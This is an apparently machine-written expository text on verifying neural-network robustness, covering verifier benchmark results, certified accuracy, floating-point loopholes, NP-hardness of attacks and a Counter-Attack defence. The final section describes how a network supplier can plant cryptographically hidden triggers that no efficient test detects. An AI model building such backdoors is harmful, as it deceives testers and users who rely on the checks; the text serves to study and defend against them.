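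Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem by building networks that are robust by design. In one type, the first layer turns every input within the budget into the same list of numbers, so all these inputs get the same label, however large the rest of the network is. Another type uses pairs of units like those in our example. They tested five verifiers on 225 such instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each, on a server without a graphics processor.

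| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | No answer in time | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Small networks can also be hard to verify. Thirty-one instances used networks with 50 inputs and at most 200 hidden units. In many of them, the budget was just below the distance to the nearest counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved only 19 of the 31, and NeuralSAT, the best of the five verifiers, solved 27. When the budget almost reaches a counterexample, even a small relaxation error prevents a proof.

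Many of the false reports came from numerical tolerances, for example when the budget was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest counterexample. The labels of such instances could also be wrong, because a numerical solver computed that distance. For 22 other instances, which use polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues checked robustness with a numerical search from 50 starting points, which can miss a counterexample.

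A separate test with networks that weren't robust exposed a more serious error. To certify robustness, a verifier has to rule out every wrong label. One widely used verifier could return the result for the last label it checked, even if it had already found that the network could output one of the earlier wrong labels. It therefore certified networks that had counterexamples. The developers have since corrected the error.

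### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers report the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Attacks give an upper limit on this share, and proofs give a lower limit, called certified accuracy.

Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on each classifier with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The maximum perturbations are measured in L∞ distance.

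| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

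For the remaining images, either the network was wrong from the start or the verifier found a counterexample. Adding the undecided images to the certified ones therefore gives an upper limit on accuracy under any attack. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, this accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but a higher upper limit, 74.6% against 72.6%, so it may be more robust but harder to verify.

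The gap is much larger if we compare these networks with ones trained only to resist attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. That is about 38 percentage points above the certified accuracy of Kaulen's network at the same perturbation size.

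Most of this gap can't be due to the verifier running out of time, since the verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided on Kaulen's network. The two networks differ in size and training. Training for certification keeps the relaxation errors small, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy, here to 57%. For the more accurate network, the 74% is an upper limit, and a better attack could lower it.

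### Proofs that fail on a real computer

Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, and we have seen that rounding can invalidate such proofs. For an extreme case, take a network that computes

max(0, x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for inputs x between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic, the output equals x, so it is always at least 1. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The computer rounds the sum back to 100 million, and the output is 0 for every input in the range.

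Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but smaller errors can be enough when an input is close to the decision boundary. Jia and Rinard showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) by finding images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified that no such images existed within the budget.

A verifier can guard against this by rounding every bound in the safe direction. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. The result may still depend on the software that later runs the network, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

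Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one program could prove an instance safe while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves in a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001, the program still receives its points, but the organisers don't use the result as evidence against a program that reported the instance as safe.

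Users usually have to trust a verifier when it claims that a network is safe. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers also output a proof of safety that a separate program can check. Such proofs may be very long, since they may have to cover every case that branch and bound examined.

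## Does NP-hardness protect a network from attack?

NP-hardness does not by itself protect a network from attack. It implies that, unless P = NP, no fast method solves every instance of the attacker's problem, which is to find an input that gets a chosen label and stays close to a given input. A fast method may still succeed on many of the networks and inputs that an attacker faces in practice.

NP-hardness does not protect a network from attack, because solving an NP-hard problem means answering every instance correctly, while an attacker only needs to succeed on a few. Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually succeed within seconds or minutes.

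### What the argument overlooks

If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some instances, but these may be as rare as one network in a billion. The hardness proofs use hand-built networks, and even Soltanalian adds only a little random noise to them. On networks with random weights and on ordinary trained ones, simple attacks usually succeed.

NP-hardness also describes a family of networks with no limit on their size, while a deployed classifier has a fixed size. For any one network, a fast attack exists in principle, which is to look up the image in a table that lists a suitable change for every possible image. For digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, the table would have about 10^1888 entries, so nobody could build it, but the lookup still counts as fast in complexity theory. A hardness theorem therefore sets no minimum on the time or money needed to attack a particular network.

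The difficulty of an attack also depends on the distance budget. In the clique reduction, a solution uses the whole budget, whereas a real attacker often has some to spare. In our small network with the reference input (0.6, 0.4), exactly one input within an L∞ budget of 0.15 gets label B. With a budget of 0.2, about 3% of the allowed inputs do. With 0.3, 12.5% do, so a few random guesses will probably find one. A generous budget often helps on trained networks, but not on every network, since even approximating the smallest distance is NP-hard.

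Finally, many attackers can choose where to start. If a spammer's method works on 1% of messages and the successes are independent, 300 messages give a 95% chance that at least one gets through. Someone who has to make one particular face pass for another has less choice. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022) lists six advantages that attackers have over defenders. One is that an attack only has to work from a single starting input, while a defence has to cover every input that the network may receive. Attackers can also study the finished network, while its designers have to guess what future attacks will look like and keep the network accurate as well as robust.

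### A network that is hard to trigger

Hardness protects a network only if every computationally feasible attack nearly always fails on networks and reference inputs drawn as they arise in practice. Theorists call this average-case hardness. Marro's more practical criterion is that fooling the network should cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, and factoring is the best-known example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method for ordinary computers recovers them quickly from their product. In 2020, Boudot and colleagues needed about 2,700 core-years to factor a 250-digit number, and many encryption keys use numbers with 617 digits. The difficulty depends on how the numbers are chosen, because half of all whole numbers are even and so have 2 as a factor.

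A problem can be useful for security without being NP-complete. Factoring is probably an example, since NP would equal co-NP if factoring were NP-complete. NP-completeness is also not enough for security, because the typical instances of an NP-complete problem can be easy.

We can turn factoring into an input synthesis problem. The network's inputs are the binary digits of two numbers, p and q, with k digits each. For every digit p_i of the first number and q_j of the second, a hidden unit computes

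max(0, p_i + q_j − 1),

which is 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each of these values by 2^(i + j), counting digit positions from zero on the right, and adding them up gives the product P. The output is

max(0, 1 − |P − N|),

where N is the number to factor. The output is 1 if P equals N, and 0 if P is any other whole number.

For N = 15 and k = 3, there are nine such hidden units. The inputs 011 and 101, which stand for 3 and 5, switch on four of them, with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. These add up to 15, so the output is 1. The only other solution swaps the two numbers, because 1 × 15 would need four binary digits for the 15.

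If N is the product of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each, the network has about a million of these units, and a computer can run it quickly on any input. (The weights are enormous, so with 32-bit numbers the network would have to do long multiplication with carries.) Only two of the 2^2048 possible inputs trigger the signal. Whoever chose the primes knows both inputs, but anyone else would have to factor N to find either one.

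This works only if every input is 0 or 1. With N = 15, setting all six inputs to 32/49 gives every hidden unit the value 15/49. The weights add up to 49, so P is 15 and the output is 1, even though the inputs don't give the factors of 15. A similar trick works for larger numbers.

The method used in the 3SAT network prevents this. Let E be the sum of the distances from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and change the output to

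max(0, 1 − |P − N| − 4^k · E).

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 changes P by at most 4^k · E, so the output can be positive only if the rounded inputs encode a factorisation. This is an ordinary input synthesis problem in which every input has reference value ½, the L∞ budget is ½, and the output must be positive.

Gradient descent on the output doesn't help, because the gradient is zero except very close to the two solutions. An attacker could look at the hidden units instead, but any method that worked reliably could also be used to factor large numbers.

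The example doesn't show how to protect an image classifier. An attacker can get a positive output from this network only by solving the hard problem. A classifier would be protected only if every way of reaching a wrong label were equally hard, and ordinary classifiers have many easy ways to reach one.

### Can a classifier rely on hard problems?

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, describe a setting in which computational hardness cannot protect any classifier. They assume that an input's n coordinates are independent, that distance is the number of changed coordinates, and that the classifier is wrong on some fixed share of ordinary inputs, such as 1%. They prove that a polynomial-time attack can then turn almost any input into a misclassified one by changing a number of coordinates roughly proportional to √n.

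An example of our own shows why so few changes are enough. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 random bits, and the classifier is wrong whenever more than 5,100 of them are 1, which happens for about 2% of inputs. Nearly every input has at least 4,850 ones, so an attacker can cause an error by changing at most 251 bits, or about 2.5%.

Here it is obvious which bits to change, but the theorem also covers classifiers whose errors follow no simple pattern. Roughly, the attack goes through the coordinates in turn, estimates from random samples how likely the input is to end up misclassified, and changes a coordinate when doing so raises that probability enough. The attacker only needs to query the classifier, look up true labels and draw new random inputs, and doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

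The theorem doesn't apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. It also doesn't cover L∞ distance.

In other settings, hardness can help protect a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start with any task that has a fairly accurate but vulnerable classifier. They attach a digital signature to each input, a short code that is easy to check but infeasible to produce without a secret key. The new classifier checks the signature first and refuses to label the input if the signature is invalid.

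An attacker who changes the input now needs a new signature to match. Signatures are short, so replacing one adds little to the distance from the original input. Inputs that give the chosen output therefore still exist nearby, and an attacker with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible signature. A polynomial-time attacker can't find one without breaking the signature scheme.

The classifier also needs each signature's public key. If this key is part of the input, an attacker could replace it with one whose secret key they know. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that turning one valid key into another requires more changes than the budget allows.

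This doesn't contradict the theorem of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which assumes that the input's coordinates are independent, because a signature depends on the rest of the input.

The signed classifier can refuse to answer, which isn't always acceptable. A car, for example, has to react to a road sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore construct a second task with two labels and no option to refuse. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed on this task, but attackers with unlimited power can make the classifier wrong about half the time, no better than guessing.

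We doubt that the signature method would help much with ordinary images. A signature shows that nobody has altered the input since it was signed, but it doesn't make the classifier better at recognising what the input contains. If a camera signed its photographs, an attacker could still put a sticker on a road sign before the camera photographed it. Garg and colleagues present their tasks as proof that hardness can help in principle, and leave image classification as an open question.

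They also prove a converse. Suppose that a computer can generate a task's inputs efficiently, and that attackers with limited computing power do noticeably worse than unlimited ones. Then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a satisfying assignment, although no efficient method has a realistic chance of finding one. This kind of protection therefore requires average-case hardness. P ≠ NP isn't known to be enough, because nobody has shown that it implies that any problem in NP is hard on average.

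### Hardness can work against the defender

Training a robust classifier is a computational problem too, and it may be the harder one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
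- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" argues against two explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable to attack: that no robust classifier exists, and that finding one takes too much data. The first is doubtful, at least for images, because people seem to be fairly robust classifiers. Against the second, the paper proves that if a robust classifier exists, a modest amount of data is often enough to identify it. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so 2^d candidates require only a number of examples proportional to d. However, comparing all the candidates could take exponential time.

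Their main result shows that the third reason is possible. They construct a task with two classes that a simple linear classifier can learn to tell apart, but small changes to the input fool this classifier. A robust classifier also exists, and it relies on a few randomly chosen directions in which the classes are far apart. In these directions, many of the classes' averages match those of pure noise. An algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as common forms of gradient descent do, needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier.

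The theorem doesn't cover every learning method, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for all of them. Because the task is artificial, the theorem also doesn't establish which of the four reasons applies to photographs. The fourth reason has proved at least partly right for photographs. When the paper appeared, the best defence was less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 under small L∞ changes. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% under strong attacks.

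Attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi argue that finding weights that make one robust, even around a single input, is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at this level, such as the backdoor question, involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. An attacker only has to decide whether some input within the budget gets the wrong label, whereas someone training a robust network has to decide whether there are weights for which every input within the budget keeps its label.

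For example, to satisfy the formula "a or b" in an NP problem, we can choose the values of both variables. At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, we might choose only a, and the formula must then be true for either value of b. Setting a to true works here. With 50 variables that we choose and 50 that we don't, there are 2^50 possible choices, and checking one of them could mean trying 2^50 settings of the other variables.

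Most theorists believe that the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems harder than any in NP. If so, a machine that solved every NP problem instantly would make attacks easy, but still wouldn't give a fast method that always finds robust weights. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this explains why attackers keep breaking new defences.

Their formal definition, as printed, requires weights such that *if* they are valid, the network is robust. Any invalid weights would satisfy this, so we read the "if" as "and". The definition also doesn't require the network to be accurate. Setting every weight to zero gives all inputs the same label, which makes the network perfectly robust but useless. The problem is therefore trivial when all the weights can be chosen freely, and its hardness depends on restrictions that rule out such weights. In practice, the difficulty is making a network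 both robust and accurate.

Another objection is that both results concern the worst case, as Marro and Lombardi acknowledge. They still expect the gap to matter, partly because programs that solve logical formulas do much worse on second-level problems than on ordinary satisfiability. But attacks are usually easy in practice even though attacking is NP-complete. If the complexity class predicts the difficulty of attacks so poorly, we see little reason to trust it to predict the difficulty of training. Attackers also move last and need only one success, and these advantages could explain the broken defences without complexity theory.

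### Checking each input as it arrives

The result on robust training doesn't apply to defences that run when the network receives an input. Marro and Lombardi propose one called Counter-Attack. For each input, it runs an attack to look for another input within distance ε that the network labels differently. If it finds one, it flags the original input, which then goes to a slower and more reliable classifier, such as a person.

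This works because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε away and has a different label, then x is also at most ε away from x′. An exact search around x′ will therefore find x or a closer input with a different label, and flag x′.

In our small network, the reference input (0.6, 0.4) has label A and is 0.15 from the decision boundary in L∞ distance. Counter-Attack accepts it with ε = 0.1. An attacker who wants an unflagged input with label B must move more than 0.1 past the boundary, for example to (0.86, 0.14). This raises the required change from 0.15 to just over 0.25.

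The attacker must now find an input with the wrong label such that every input within ε of it also has that label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while running an exact version of Counter-Attack is NP-complete, so the defender now has the easier task in terms of complexity classes.

This is again a worst-case result. In the small network, an attacker can defeat the check by moving the input a little further, and Marro and Lombardi expect the check to be easy to fool when the attacker can move the input much further than ε. The defence also needs an exact search for every input, which is practical only for small networks. If most genuine inputs are within ε of a decision boundary, the check flags most of them.

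A faster version uses ordinary attacks instead of an exact search. Every input it flags has a differently labelled neighbour within ε, but it can miss other inputs that have one. Marro and Lombardi found that the distances from a group of attacks predicted the true distances very well on small networks (the average R² was above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), so the defender could correct for the attacks' usual overestimate of the distance. But they measured this on ordinary test images, and Marro points out that an attacker would look for unusual inputs on which the defender's search does badly.

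### What a failed search is worth

Average-case hardness can also help someone who wants to hide bad behaviour in a network. If testers try 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and none causes a failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind they tested would cause one.

This is useful evidence about accidents, but weak evidence about someone who already knows a rare input that works. Our factoring network would pass any realistic number of random tests, and a gradient search would find nothing either, but the person who chose the primes could trigger the signal at will. A complete verifier could find the trigger in theory, but only by factoring N.

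Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant behaviour that no efficient test can detect. Wurm discusses this result.

Wurm's own result on backdoors is about the worst case. When a planted trigger's pixel values come from a finite list, no test for the trigger that runs a robustness verifier only polynomially many times can always give the right answer, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which theorists do not expect. Wurm notes that many particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

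How much we can learn from a failed search therefore depends partly on who made the network. If nobody had a reason to hide anything, we can expect the search to do about as well as it does on similar networks with known faults. Testers can measure its success rate by having colleagues plant triggers in copies of the network and counting how many the search finds. That rate doesn't apply to a trigger that someone has hidden cryptographically. When the supplier may be hostile, testers also need evidence about where the weights came from, such as records of the training run or what they need to repeat it.
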